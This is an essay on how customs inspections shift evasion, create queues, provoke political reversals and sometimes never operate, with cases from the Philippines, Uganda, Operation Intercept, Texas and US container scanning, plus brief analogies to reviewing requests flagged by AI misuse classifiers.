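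A simple model explains why the larger evaders moved. Each way of smuggling has a set-up cost and a running cost that rises with the share of goods smuggled. An importer who chooses that share to make the most money earns

profit = (duty at stake)² ÷ (4 × running-cost parameter) − set-up cost

The duty at stake is the tariff rate multiplied by the value of the imports. Splitting shipments cost little to set up but was expensive to continue because of the extra packing and freight, and the lower limits raised that expense. Using a zone probably required a licensed firm or a partner inside it, but each shipment was then cheap. Importers with enough duty at stake could recover the set-up cost, so stricter checks gave them a reason to move to a zone. They might then smuggle even more than before, because the running cost was lower.

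The government lost money on the new rule. The rule brought about 125,000 small shipments under inspection in 15 months, and the inspection companies charged at least $225 for each, for a total of $28 million. At the average tariff of 17.8%, a shipment had to be worth about $1,260 for its entire duty to cover the fee. Yang estimated that the government lost another $33.3 million in duty on goods diverted to the zones. The gains were $24.6 million, which left a net loss of $36.8 million.

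A more recent case involved better equipment rather than wider coverage. In 2018, Uganda installed cargo scanners at two crossings on its Kenyan border. A scanner can show that a truck holds more goods than the importer declared, or different goods, but it cannot show their price. Davies, McNabb and Palanský (2024), in *You Can't Tax What You Can't See*, compared these crossings with others and found that importers declared larger quantities of taxed goods after the change, but at lower prices. Taxes collected at the two crossings fell by an estimated 9.8%.

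Davies and colleagues suggest that revenue could fall even though importers had lost two ways of cheating, because low prices spread to goods that importers had previously declared honestly. A firm that starts understating the price of one shipment may have to use the same price for the rest to avoid suspicion. Its low prices also make other firms' low prices look normal. The size of the loss is less certain than the change in how importers cheated, because the estimate depends on comparing individual products, and total trade and taxes showed little effect.

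Neither case proves that stricter inspection is futile. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, found that countries which hired private inspectors later collected much more import duty, while their other tax revenues grew at about the same rate as before. A whole inspection programme may leave fewer alternatives than the Philippine reform, which closed one exemption but left an attractive alternative open. The likely effect of a stricter AI classifier also depends on the alternatives it leaves open. If someone can split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones, as Philippine importers split their shipments, the classifier may burden honest specialists without preventing much misuse.

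Honest traders can gain from inspection when it gives buyers useful information. *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections* (Beverelli, Braml and colleagues, 2022) estimated that requiring these inspections reduced trade by 4.9% on average but increased trade in food by 13.8%. An importer cannot easily tell whether food from abroad is safe, so a certificate may be worth more than it costs. A user whose request is wrongly blocked by a classifier gets no comparable benefit in return for the delay.

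### Why officers inspect unfamiliar traders too much

Risk-based inspection works only if the agency can estimate risk, and it knows least about traders it rarely sees. In Serbian customs data from 2006 to 2016, Hillberry and co-authors found that officers were more likely to inspect kinds of shipments that had arrived less often. Purdue University's *Risk Management Streamlines Import Inspections* (2022) notes that most Serbian shipments were of this kind, so the agency was inspecting more than it needed to maintain compliance.

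Hillberry, Karabay and Tan (2022), in *Risk management in border inspection*, explain this through ambiguity, which means uncertainty about the probability itself. Suppose that an officer's best guess is that 5% of shipments from each of two importers break the rules. For an importer with a long record, the true figure might lie between 4% and 6%. For a newcomer it might be anywhere from zero to 30%. A cautious officer who acts on the worst plausible figure will treat the newcomer as six times as risky as the best guess implies. If newcomers as a group really do break the rules 5% of the time, nearly all the extra inspections will fall on honest people. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

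More information can therefore reduce inspections without making officers less cautious. In the researchers' model, reducing uncertainty by 66.7% allowed the agency to search 70.2% less with no loss of compliance. No agency has demonstrated a reduction that large, and the result depends on whether the model is right about why officers inspect newcomers. Rare shipments may also be riskier in ways that officers can see but that are not recorded in the data. Hillberry and colleagues describe the Serbian pattern only as consistent with their explanation.

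Evidence from Albania provides some support, since the imports that customs saw least often grew most when inspections fell. This could be because officers had been checking unfamiliar traders too much, although rare shipments may also be easier to discourage. Many agencies give lighter checks to firms with a proven record, but this does not help a new firm build one. An AI company could have the same difficulty with a small laboratory that opens an account and immediately asks about viruses. Its reviewers may keep stopping the laboratory because they have no evidence in its favour, even if they have none against it.

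### Why a small increase can cause a backlog

Even well-chosen inspections can cause long delays if there are too many for the staff. Suppose that officers inspect shipments one at a time and can complete 100 a day on average. Shipments arrive at random moments and some take longer than others. The average time from joining the queue to leaving inspection is then

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

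Capacity and arrivals are both daily numbers, and the answer is in days.

Let W be the average time a shipment spends in the system, in days, and L the average number of shipments there. A new arrival must wait for L inspections and then its own, each taking 1/100 of a day, so W = (L + 1)/100. L also equals the number of daily arrivals multiplied by the average time each shipment stays, so L = arrivals × W. Substituting this into the first equation gives the formula, W = 1/(100 − arrivals).

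| Arrivals per day | Spare capacity per day | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 day | 99 |

Raising the number of inspections from 80 a day to 90 adds only a twentieth of a day of delay, which traders may hardly notice, but raising it from 95 to 99 adds four fifths of a day. At a port that handles 1,000 shipments daily, the second increase raises the inspection rate from 9.5% to 9.9%. An official who had watched the earlier increases cause no trouble would have little reason to expect the longer delay.

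The time rises so steeply because officers cannot save idle hours for later. If no shipments arrive for an hour in the morning, officers lose that hour, and an afternoon rush still causes a queue. They soon catch up if they have 20 inspections a day to spare, but with only one to spare, the effects of one bad afternoon can last for weeks.

The formula no longer applies once arrivals exceed capacity, because the queue keeps growing. If the agency can inspect 100 shipments a day and 105 arrive each day for 20 days, the backlog grows by about 100. Reducing arrivals to 95 a day then frees five inspections a day for the backlog, so clearing it takes another 20 days. The agency may therefore face weeks of complaints even if it reverses its decision promptly.

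A loss of staff has the same effect as an increase in inspections. With 80 arrivals a day, reducing capacity from 100 to 85 raises the average time from 0.05 days to 0.2. This may help explain the longer waits in Uruguay after its hiring freeze. But the formula is too simple to predict the size of such a change, because real ports have several officers working side by side and their shipments often arrive together on one ship.

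Officers can also respond to a queue by inspecting each shipment less thoroughly, which raises capacity and shortens the wait. The superficial examinations that GAO found may be one result. Recorded delays will then get shorter while the detection rate falls. In principle, new equipment can raise capacity without lowering the detection rate. When Uganda's government installed scanners, it forecast that they would increase the number of trucks it could inspect from 300 a day to 200 an hour.

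Queues of this kind form when people review what AI classifiers flag. They seldom form at the classifiers themselves, because a company can run many copies at once. If a slightly stricter classifier sends a team of reviewers 99 cases a day instead of 95, the average wait could grow fivefold. A designer should therefore test a new threshold against the reviewers' spare capacity on a busy day before releasing it.

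### Keeping some checks random

Targeting lets officers stop fewer honest traders, but it also limits what the agency can learn. If officers open only the shipments that the system scores as risky, they will find violations only among those. Each violation they find seems to confirm the scores, while smugglers whose shipments look safe never appear in the records. The agency therefore cannot tell whether the traders it scores as low-risk are honest.

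Ferrier and Springborn (2009), in *Random Inspections Reveal Import Risks*, studied this problem for pests and diseases entering the United States. They used federal cargo inspection records to model how many random checks a port should make. Randomly inspecting cargo and passengers that seem safe more often can reveal when a particular product or origin has become risky. They recommend more random checks where the inspection record is short, because the estimate of risk is least certain there.

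This differs from the excessive checking of newcomers that Hillberry and colleagues criticised only if the agency learns from its inspections. Inspecting a limited random sample of newcomers and recording the results reduces the uncertainty, so the agency can lower the inspection rate. Without a useful record, officers who inspect newcomers out of caution will treat the next one with the same suspicion.

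The checks also have to be thorough. If officers randomly inspect 300 low-risk shipments and find no violations, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such shipments break the rules. This assumes that officers recognise every violation they meet. If they miss half, the agency can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 2%. GAO found that US inspections were too poor in quality to provide reliable information about whether customs should examine similar shipments.

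Random checks find few violations, so a busy agency will be tempted to drop them first. They are harder to drop if the agency sets aside a fixed number each day that its staff can handle. An AI company can ask reviewers to read a random sample of the requests that its classifier allowed, where customers have agreed to this. But serious misuse may be much rarer than customs fraud. If one allowed request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So the company would have to read more of the requests that the classifier nearly blocked, and keep a smaller random sample of the rest to look for kinds of misuse that the classifier does not detect.

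## Judging when delays will provoke a political reversal

Governments sometimes keep a check despite the long delays it causes. In Uruguay, the median wait for an inspected export more than doubled in eight years, and customs went on inspecting. Two inspection drives at the border between the United States and Mexico ended much sooner, one after about three weeks and the other after nine days. In both cases, officials said they stopped because Mexico had agreed to do more. The delays had also become very costly by then, so these cases are a good test of whether delays or bargaining ended the checks.

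### Operation Intercept

Richard Nixon promised in his 1968 campaign to attack illegal drugs at their source, and in office he started with Mexican marijuana. At 2:30 p.m. on Sunday 21 September 1969, federal officers set out to search everyone and everything entering from Mexico. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, notes that many Americans had crossed for the afternoon and would face the searches on their way home. At San Ysidro, opposite Tijuana, the line of cars was two and a half miles long within an hour and reached six miles later that day.

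According to Gooberman's *Operation Intercept*, inspectors had previously given about one car in twenty a three-minute examination and spent less than a minute on each of the others. The new policy allowed no exceptions to the examination. In practice, the average time per vehicle rose from about one minute to two or three. Brecher considered this too short for a thorough search, but it meant that cars arrived faster than officers could inspect them, so the queues kept growing. In the first week, the officers strip-searched 1,824 people and made 33 arrests.

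Drivers commonly waited two to four hours, and the historian James Martin said on the podcast 15 Minute History that the longest waits were six hours. By the third day, shops on the American side had lost more than half their business, and Time magazine reported that trade in Mexican border towns was down 40% to 75%. Some Mexicans with jobs in the United States lost them because they kept arriving late. An American business representative in Mexico City estimated that the American side lost about $10 million in total, while Mexican businesses estimated their own losses at about $8 million.

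Officers seized 3,202 pounds of marijuana in three weeks, or about 150 pounds a day, roughly the daily average for the previous year, before the drive. A federal spokesman said the big smugglers had heard about the operation and stayed away. Successful deterrence would leave little to seize, so the price of marijuana is a better test. Students and clinic patients in Los Angeles reported paying $10.13 an ounce in May and $11.87 in October, a 17% increase. Police and customs officers in some other cities reported that prices had doubled. But marijuana had been scarce since June because of a drought and a Mexican crackdown, so neither figure isolates the effect of the searches. Smugglers also switched to light aircraft and remote trails, much as Philippine importers had moved their goods to another route.

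The United States-Mexican Border Cities Association began organising a protest on the second day. It asked its 30 member cities to contact their congressmen, governors and mayors. The chamber of commerce in Laredo, Texas, complained that nobody had consulted it. In Mexico City, legislators from every party condemned the searches, and campaigners started a boycott of American goods. President Gustavo Díaz Ordaz publicly called the operation a "bureaucratic error". His foreign secretary, Antonio Carrillo Flores, broke diplomatic protocol by writing to Nixon personally.

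The US government's own Bureau of the Budget was among the strongest critics. In a memo on 29 September, it told the White House that the task force behind the operation had supplied no cost estimates and had not considered how American border towns would react.

Officers eased the searches after about ten days, which may be why Gooberman dates the operation's end to 2 October. The two governments announced the formal end on 10 October, and traffic flowed freely the next day. "Operation Cooperation" replaced Intercept. Under it, the United States would remove unnecessary delays and the two countries would hold talks on drugs.

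### Why Intercept ended early

Officials almost certainly designed the searches to put pressure on Mexico. Three months before the searches began, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman told him in a memo, since declassified, that the task force wanted Mexico to "be forced into a program of defoliation" of marijuana plants through strict inspection at the border (Doyle, *Operation Intercept*, 2003). G. Gordon Liddy, a Treasury adviser, later called the operation extortion. *Operation Intercept* (1980), a scholarly article with the same title, concludes that the aim was to publicise Nixon's war on crime and make Mexico comply, and that interception was never the real purpose. On 7 October Nixon told Ehrlichman that it was time to negotiate because "we have proved our point pretty effectively".

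That explains why the searches began, but not why they ended when they did. If the United States stopped because it had obtained what it wanted, the searches should have lasted until Mexico made a substantial concession. By 10 October Mexico had agreed to little more than talks, which it had not been refusing. In July Díaz Ordaz had told the American ambassador that he would be glad for discussions to continue at a high level. The two countries did not settle the details of a joint programme until December, two months after the searches ended.

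The operation also ended early. Officials had expected it to last about a month, according to the State Department's *Telegram 140240 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Mexico* (1969). Around 5 October, the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned Nixon that it was becoming a serious problem for relations with Mexico. Two days later, Nixon declared the point proved. As late as 9 October, a source close to the talks told the New York Times that the United States did not intend to call off the operation. The next day, State Department officials proposed a retreat and the Justice Department agreed. The Treasury objected but had no White House support.

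The searches could still have been part of a successful bargain. Governments often refuse a concession in public shortly before making it, and pressure can work faster than planned. Doyle credits the crisis with pushing Mexico to spend more on destroying drug crops, including a herbicide campaign in the 1970s. But most plausibly, Washington began the searches to force Mexico to act and stopped early because they were increasingly harming relations. Complaints from American shopkeepers probably contributed to that decision, although the timing fits the Mexican government's protests better.

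Friction and bargaining are hard to separate here because the United States was using the friction to bargain with Mexico. Liddy believed the United States could bear the disruption far longer than Mexico could. That may have been true of the two national economies, but the businesses themselves estimated that the American side of the border was losing at least as much money as the Mexican side.

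### The Texas truck inspections

On 6 April 2022, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state troopers to give vehicles arriving from Mexico an extra safety inspection. He was responding to the federal government's decision to end a pandemic rule that let it expel migrants quickly. Federal customs officers already screened the trucks for drugs and people. The troopers stopped them again a short distance further on, and had authority to check only their mechanical condition.

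The Washington Times (2022) reported that waits rose from 52 minutes to a peak of 335 in El Paso, and from under half an hour to five hours at one Laredo bridge. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022) put the fall in commercial traffic at as much as 60%. Drivers paid by the load reported making one trip a day instead of four.

Estimates of the losses measure different things. The bridge at Pharr lost about $202 million a day in trade, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022). The Perryman Group's *The Economic Costs of the Recent Border Delays* put the cost to the Texas economy at $4.2 billion. This consultancy estimate includes knock-on effects and assumes nine days of disruption at about $470 million a day, so its accuracy depends on the model used. The head of the fruit and vegetable importers' association gave a simpler figure, saying in The Texas Tribune's *Abbott ends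 inspections that clogged commercial traffic at U.S.-Mexico border* (2022) that $180 million of fresh produce was stuck in Mexico, about six days' normal trade.

In eight days the troopers found no drugs, weapons or other contraband, according to police data reported by The Texas Tribune (2022). But by 14 April they had carried out 6,096 inspections and taken 1,423 trucks out of service, or 23%, for faults such as defective brakes, according to an official's email released by the Texas Department of Public Safety (2022), the state police. The newspaper's totals were lower. The inspections therefore improved road safety, but Abbott had promoted them mainly as a way to stop smuggling.

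The head of the state police, like the federal spokesman in 1969, said smugglers had stayed away. Adam Isacson of WOLA, a human rights group, doubted it. A smuggler willing to risk the federal inspection had little more to fear from a trooper looking at tyres, and many drugs cross in passenger cars anyway.

The Texas International Produce Association wrote to Governor Abbott on 11 April, complaining that his order had "wreaked havoc" on supply chains, as quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. Mexican truckers blocked the bridge at Pharr. The state's agriculture commissioner, a fellow Republican, called the inspections political theatre. The Texas Tribune's *Delays, closures and chaos mount at Texas-Mexico border crossings* (2022) reports that the federal customs agency publicly blamed Texas for the waits and called the inspections unnecessary.

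Abbott began to lift the truck inspections on 13 April. SupplyChainBrain's *Texas Governor Halts Some Truck Inspections on Border Snarl* (2022) reported that he lifted them first at the crossing from Nuevo León, whose governor had agreed to check trucks on the Mexican side. Abbott reached agreements with three more governors over the next two days, and the inspections ended on 15 April.

Those agreements are weak evidence that Abbott got what he wanted. Nuevo León promised new checkpoints, but it has only 9 miles of the 1,200-mile border. The other three governors said they would continue measures they already had. WOLA described the first agreement as an apparent "face-saving deal". Abbott's order of 6 April made no demand of Mexico, although a governor might not put such a demand in writing.

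Publicity is another possible motive. Guadalupe Correa-Cabrera, a political scientist, called the inspections a spectacle for an election year. A politician who wanted headlines could stop once he had them, whatever the delays cost. A short inspection campaign that ends with a small concession fits this explanation about as well as it fits a reversal caused by the delays, and much the same is true of Intercept.

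### When the Texas inspections came back

Abbott had threatened to bring the inspections back if the Mexican governors disappointed him, and in May 2023 troopers resumed them, stopping every truck at Brownsville. The Texas Tribune's *Texas troopers renew inspections of commercial vehicles at Brownsville border bridge* (2023) reported delays of 8 to 24 hours. The main bridge normally handled about 1,100 trucks a day but was now processing about 400. By the following week the state was inspecting only a small percentage of trucks. In FreightWaves' *Texas scales back border truck inspections amid backlog*, a federal customs official said that inspecting 100% of trucks had caused the trouble and that traffic could flow again.

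Another round of checks began that September and ran into October, at least the fourth since April 2022 by FreightWaves' count. Mexico's trucking chamber said the checks had stranded 19,000 trucks carrying $1.9 billion of goods. Mexico's foreign ministry asked the US government to mediate. Land Line noted that Texas ended the checks at Eagle Pass and immediately began them in Laredo. Mexico News Daily later reported another round in El Paso.

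Texas therefore kept both the power to inspect and the will to use it after the protests of April 2022. At most, the protests shortened one inspection drive. Complaints may not end a burdensome control, and a single reversal may not be permanent. The Brownsville round is the most useful of these cases for a designer, because the state kept a small number of inspections that the crossing could handle.

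### Duty-free parcels from China

In 2025 the United States ended a customs exemption for goods from China, restored it within days, and then successfully ended it again. The exemption had let parcels worth up to $800 enter free of duty and with very little paperwork. President Donald Trump first ended it on 4 February. The postal service stopped accepting parcels from mainland China and Hong Kong that day and resumed the next. On 7 February Trump restored the exemption until the government had adequate systems to collect the duty.

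Customs had been receiving several million low-value parcels a day, many of them from China, and nobody had set up a way to assess and collect duty on each one. In April Trump announced that the exemption would end on 2 May, which gave carriers a month's notice. The new rules made the companies carrying postal parcels responsible for collecting the duty. They could charge a percentage of the value or a flat fee per parcel instead of working out the correct tariff for each item. Large online sellers had time to move stock into American warehouses.

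The change still burdened honest buyers, because many goods became more expensive or unavailable. But preparation had replaced much of the unpredictable delay with a known charge, and the government did not restore the exemption a second time. In August it extended the measure to the rest of the world. Many foreign postal services were not ready and suspended deliveries, and the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for mail, reported that postal traffic to the United States had fallen by more than 80%. The government kept the measure anyway. Congress has also voted to repeal the statutory exemption from July 2027.

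The August disruption is hard to reconcile with any theory that severe delays lead to reversals. The policy may have lasted because many of the people who lost most were small sellers abroad, who had no vote and little influence in Washington. American textile manufacturers had campaigned for years to end the exemption and had a direct interest in keeping it from being restored.

### Britain's postponed import checks

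Britain avoided a sudden queue by postponing its checks on goods from the European Union. The EU began full checks on British goods as soon as Britain left the single market at the end of 2020. Britain planned to phase in its own checks during 2021, but changed the timetable in March 2021, September 2021, April 2022 and August 2023. In April 2022 the minister responsible, Jacob Rees-Mogg, said that going ahead would have been an act of self-harm when prices were already rising.

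Food importers feared delays and higher costs, and ministers feared empty shelves. But postponing the checks left ports with idle inspection posts they had already built, and British farmers complained that their exports faced checks while competing imports did not. Vets and plant health experts warned of diseases and pests. These groups were organised too, but their losses depended on something that might happen, while importers could name the date when their costs would rise.

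Britain began requiring health certificates for many animal and plant products in January 2024 and inspecting some of the goods in April, but it had not yet started checks on most EU fruit and vegetables. In May 2025 the government agreed to negotiate a food and plant health agreement with the EU that would make most of the checks unnecessary. The next month it postponed the fruit and vegetable checks until 31 January 2027, and some of them may never start if the agreement takes effect.

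These repeated waivers don't clearly count as erosion of the controls. EU farms and factories followed much the same standards in 2021 as in 2020, so the government could argue that the risk was low. That argument is weaker for animal diseases, which can spread whatever the rules require.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Political economists have a standard explanation for why a government might drop a control that is worth more than it costs. Mancur Olson, an economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people do not automatically organise to defend an interest they share. Each of them gains from a successful campaign whether or not she helped to pay for it. She will therefore contribute only if

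increase in the chance of success × her own stake > cost of contributing

Suppose that an inspection programme costs 100 importers $50,000 each and is worth $1 each to ten million residents. Its total benefit of $10 million is twice its cost of $5 million. Suppose also that contributing $1,000 to a campaign raises its chance of success by five percentage points. Contributing is worthwhile for an importer, who would gain $2,500 on average, but not for a resident, who would gain five cents. The importers therefore campaign against the programme while the residents do nothing, and the government hears almost entirely from the importers.

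Importers can also be tempted to let others pay for a protest. This is why Olson considered group size and organisations that give their members something else of value, such as legal advice or market data. A trade association that already has staff and members can protest without first raising money from people who would rather not pay.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea by asking who benefits from a policy as well as who bears the burden. When a few people bear the burden of a policy that benefits many, Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because the policy usually needs a politician or campaigner to speak for the scattered beneficiaries. Both border drives fit this description, with Nixon and Abbott as the entrepreneurs. A control of this kind depends heavily on its sponsor staying interested. When a few people bear the burden and a few others benefit,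 both sides have a reason to organise, as the importers and the textile manufacturers did over Chinese parcels. A control with organised beneficiaries should be harder to reverse.

Applying the theory to these cases takes some care. According to Martin, about 60% of letters to the White House about Intercept supported it, so supporters did speak up. Many of the commuters and truck drivers who lost hours in the queues belonged to no powerful organisation. Mexico's foreign secretary could reach Nixon with one letter, an advantage that didn't depend on the size of his group.

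### Four conditions to check in advance

These cases suggest four things that a designer could record before introducing a control, and that later events could prove wrong.

| Case | Start | Organised opposition | Losses | Benefit the public could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept, 1969 | Overnight | Border cities, Mexican government | Lost sales | Few extra seizures | Ended in 20 days |
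| Texas, April 2022 | Within days | Produce and truck firms | Stranded goods | Unsafe trucks, no drugs | Ended in 9 days |
| Chinese parcels, February 2025 | Overnight | Carriers and sellers | Stopped parcels | Little duty collected | Paused in days |
| Chinese parcels, May 2025 | A month's notice | Sellers, with manufacturers opposing them | Higher prices | Duty collected | Remained |
| British food checks | Announced well ahead | Importers, with farmers opposing them | Forecast costs | None before checks began | Postponed, partly introduced |

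A designer can judge how suddenly a delay will arrive by comparing the expected wait in the first week with the normal one, and by noting how much warning people will have. In El Paso the peak wait was more than six times the usual one. Importers in Peru could allow extra time for a slow port, but a driver already on the road with a load of avocados cannot. Uruguay's exporters also lost a great deal, but their waits grew over years, and no single week gave them an obvious reason to protest. Suddenness may also explain part of the reaction to the export controls on Fable 5, which took the model away from every customer at once. However, Britain's importers had plenty of warning and still won repeated postponements, so notice alone does not protect a control.

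An analyst can judge **how organised the delayed people are** by listing the associations that represent them and checking whether each has staff, money and a contact in the office that can change the rule. The Border Cities Association needed one day to start its campaign. If two controls cause equal losses, the theory predicts that one affecting a few large firms will weaken sooner than one affecting thousands of individuals. If the opposite happened in many cases, that would be evidence against the theory.

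Delays are probably more likely to provoke a reversal when the people delayed can show their losses. A produce importer has invoices for the fruit that rotted, but a commuter who reaches work three hours late has little to show a newspaper, even if she is then dismissed. A designer can ask what record each group will have after a week of delays, and whether anyone else will accept it. Collecting the same information independently would be wise, because otherwise the only figures may come from people who want the control removed.

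**Whether the benefit is visible.** Officials in 1969 and 2022 argued that finding nothing was a sign of success. They might have been right, but they had no measurements from before the searches to prove it. A designer who expects a control to work by deterrence should choose the evidence in advance, such as the rate of violations in a random sample, and measure it before the control begins. Texas could count one benefit, the trucks it found with bad brakes. On that basis, it might have defended a modest road-safety programme more easily than a blockade against smugglers.

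The conditions probably do not matter equally, and five episodes are too few to show which matters most. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a sudden stop makes losses easier to prove because people can clearly compare the periods before and after it.

### The bias in studying famous reversals

Reversals attract more attention than controls that last. Suppose governments launch 100 sudden inspection drives and reverse 20 of them. If journalists and historians write about all 20 reversals but only 5 of the 80 drives that lasted, a reader will find 25 cases and conclude that 80% of such drives are reversed, when the true figure is 20%.

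The same bias affects the four conditions. Both border drives began suddenly and faced organised opponents, but most of the drives that nobody remembers may have done so too. The conditions would predict reversals only if they were more common among the controls that governments reversed than among the controls that governments kept.

A better study would use customs notices to list every large increase in inspections over a period, including those that caused little trouble. The researchers would score each increase on the four conditions, using documents written before the outcome, and then find out how long it lasted. They would include the stricter searches after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when waits of several hours were common at El Paso, because most people could see a reason for those searches. The repeated Texas inspections would also be useful, since the same governor used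 the same powers at different crossings and with different amounts of disruption. Until someone does this work, a designer can use the conditions to decide where to look for trouble, but should not use them to estimate the probability of a reversal.

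## Deciding whether to check everything

Risk-based inspection will miss a smuggler whose shipment looks safe. That may be acceptable when the loss is some unpaid duty, but it is much harder to accept for a nuclear weapon, so legislators sometimes order an agency to check everything. The United States has four checks of this kind, with very different results. Nearly every sea container arriving at an American port passes a radiation detector. Airlines and their suppliers screen all the cargo that travels on passenger aircraft. Customs X-rays a growing minority of vehicles at land crossings. A 2007 law also requires a scan of every container at a foreign port before it sails for the United States, but that check has never operated.

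### Trials at foreign ports

The 2007 law bars a container from entering the United States unless someone has scanned it abroad with both a radiation detector and an imaging machine, which uses X-rays or gamma rays to make a picture of the contents. The ban was due to start in July 2012. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) noted that Congress had not said who should do the scanning or pay for it.

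US customs was already arranging trials, and seven ports agreed to take part. Singapore withdrew before scanning began, Salalah in Oman postponed it, and the other five went ahead.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | Average share imaged in the trial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, United Kingdom | 20,687 | 56% |
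| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |

The low rates at Hong Kong and Busan are better evidence of how much scanning a large port would accept than of how much the equipment could do. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight. Both let drivers refuse to go through the imaging machine, because port workers worried about its radiation. US officers had already picked out most of the scanned containers as high risk, and the Busan figure covers only two months.

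Scanning a container took three to five minutes, plus another five to ten if officers had to identify a radiation source with a handheld device. At four minutes each, Hong Kong's 2,450 or so US-bound containers a day would have needed seven scanning lanes running day and night, and more to avoid queues. That would have been expensive but conceivable. Getting the containers to the scanners was harder. About half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers arrive on one ship and leave on another, as do 87% of Singapore's and 99% of Salalah's. These containers are in port only briefly and may be difficult to reach, and a truck would have to take each one to a scanner and back. Even containers that arrived at Southampton by train needed a truck to reach the scanner, at about $60 each. The terminal operator paid for this until April 2008, and the scanning of rail containers then stopped.

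Some of the scans were poor. Trucks in Hong Kong drove through the scanner too fast for a clear image, and one image from the trial ports missed a third of the container. Containers also tended to reach the scanner before US customs received their shipping data, so officers read the images without the risk information they normally had.

The ports and their governments had little to gain. Hong Kong officials saw no benefit to their own security and no sign that scanned containers moved faster afterwards. Britain lent 12 customs officers for six months, then withdrew them because the work kept them from domestic duties such as finding drugs. In May 2008 the European Parliament called on the United States to repeal the law. The next month the World Customs Organization's members unanimously warned that the law could cause unreasonable delays. Foreign officials also argued that treating every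 container as equally risky would take staff away from the dangerous ones. The European Commission said the EU might demand scans of American exports in return, and US port officials doubted that they could provide them.

Companies that had earned lighter checks by improving their own security stood to lose part of that benefit if everything was checked. GAO interviewed six of them, and three said firms would have less incentive to join or stay in the scheme.

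### What scanning abroad would cost

Security Magazine reported early estimates of the cost of scanning shipping containers overseas that ranged from $200 million to at least $16 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, later compared five options over ten years in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*.

| Option | Cost over ten years |
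|---|---:|
| Scan and image every container at 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion |
| Do the same at the 121 busiest foreign ports and reroute other cargo through them | $12–22 billion |
| Image 10% of containers at US ports | $1–2 billion extra |
| Image every container at all 74 US ports | $4–8 billion extra |
| Image every container at the 32 busiest US ports | $4–7 billion extra |

Customs was then imaging the roughly 5% of containers it considered high risk, which would cost about $1.3 billion over the same period. Scanning at all 453 foreign ports would cost $150 to $220 per container. If other countries demanded scans of American exports, the total could roughly double.

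Much of the expense came from working in so many places. Imaging every container after it reached the United States would cost about a fifth to a quarter as much as doing it abroad, but a weapon could go off in an American port before anyone had scanned it. Smugglers could avoid any of these checks by using a land crossing, a private yacht or an aircraft.

Senator Tom Coburn argued in 2014 that even $16 billion for scanning was not much compared with the $1 trillion that an attack on a major port might cost. Whether scanning is worth the money depends on how much it would reduce the chance of an attack. A $22 billion programme pays for itself against a $1 trillion attack only if it lowers the probability of one over the decade by 2.2 percentage points. Against a $58 billion attack, the lowest damage estimate GAO quoted, it would have to lower the probability by 38 points. Customs officials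 considered such an attack unlikely, but GAO criticised them for never having done a proper cost-benefit analysis, partly because they thought the law did not require one.

In 2009 four international terminal operators offered to buy and run scanners and recover the cost by charging the users of their terminals. Their plan excluded containers moving from ship to ship. Customs officials rejected it, partly because terminal operators have an incentive to move containers quickly and might not review the scan results properly.

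### How a rule can stay in law and never operate

Congress had passed a more cautious version in 2006. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, full scanning would begin only after the government found that the equipment raised few enough false alarms, would not significantly slow trade and passed several other tests. The 2007 law instead set a deadline and made most of those tests grounds for postponing it. The secretary of homeland security can extend the deadline by two years if at least two of six conditions hold, and can renew the extension without limit. One condition is that scanning would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo, so the burden on trade can legally help justify postponing full scanning indefinitely.

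Before the deadline, Secretary Janet Napolitano said, "We at this point are not going to insist on that," Security Magazine reported. In May 2012 she granted the first extension, citing disruption to trade and the lack of space at foreign ports, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in 2014 on much the same grounds. In a letter quoted by SecurityInfoWatch, he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of public money. A third extension moved the deadline to July 2018. In *Maritime Security*, GAO's 2016 testimony to Congress, Grover (2016) said the department had still not found a viable way to comply. Records of later extensions are hard to find, but the requirement was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026, with its original date of 1 July 2012.

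The department decided to exempt all ports together. Customs officials had estimated that surveying one port would take about two weeks, so a single team would have needed more than 23 years to survey the 611 ports that shipped containers to the United States. Exempting ports individually could also have sent business to the exempt ones, because their customers would avoid the cost and delay of scanning.

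Repeal would have been more honest, and in 2016 more than 100 trade associations asked Johnson to recommend it. But the extensions had spared importers the burden, so they had less reason to fight for repeal. A legislator who voted for repeal would probably have had to defend ending a search for nuclear weapons. A few House Democrats kept demanding that the department carry out the law. According to NAEGA, an association of grain exporters, the department told trade groups that it was committed to the mandate while supporting the delay. In 2018 Congress told the department to seek better scanning technology for American ports and to measure its false positives and delays, but left the foreign mandate in place.

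A rule still causes problems when it isn't used. Terminal operators in Europe did not want to buy scanners before anyone had set standards for them. State Department officials told GAO that foreign governments kept bringing up the law in talks about unrelated matters, such as American farm exports.

This history only partly supports the claim that burdened users weaken controls. Shippers and foreign governments objected strongly, but the department needed little persuading, since it had resisted the law before Congress passed it and preferred to use shipping data to select risky containers. And because the check never started, its burden on most traders was only predicted.

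### Radiation portals at American seaports

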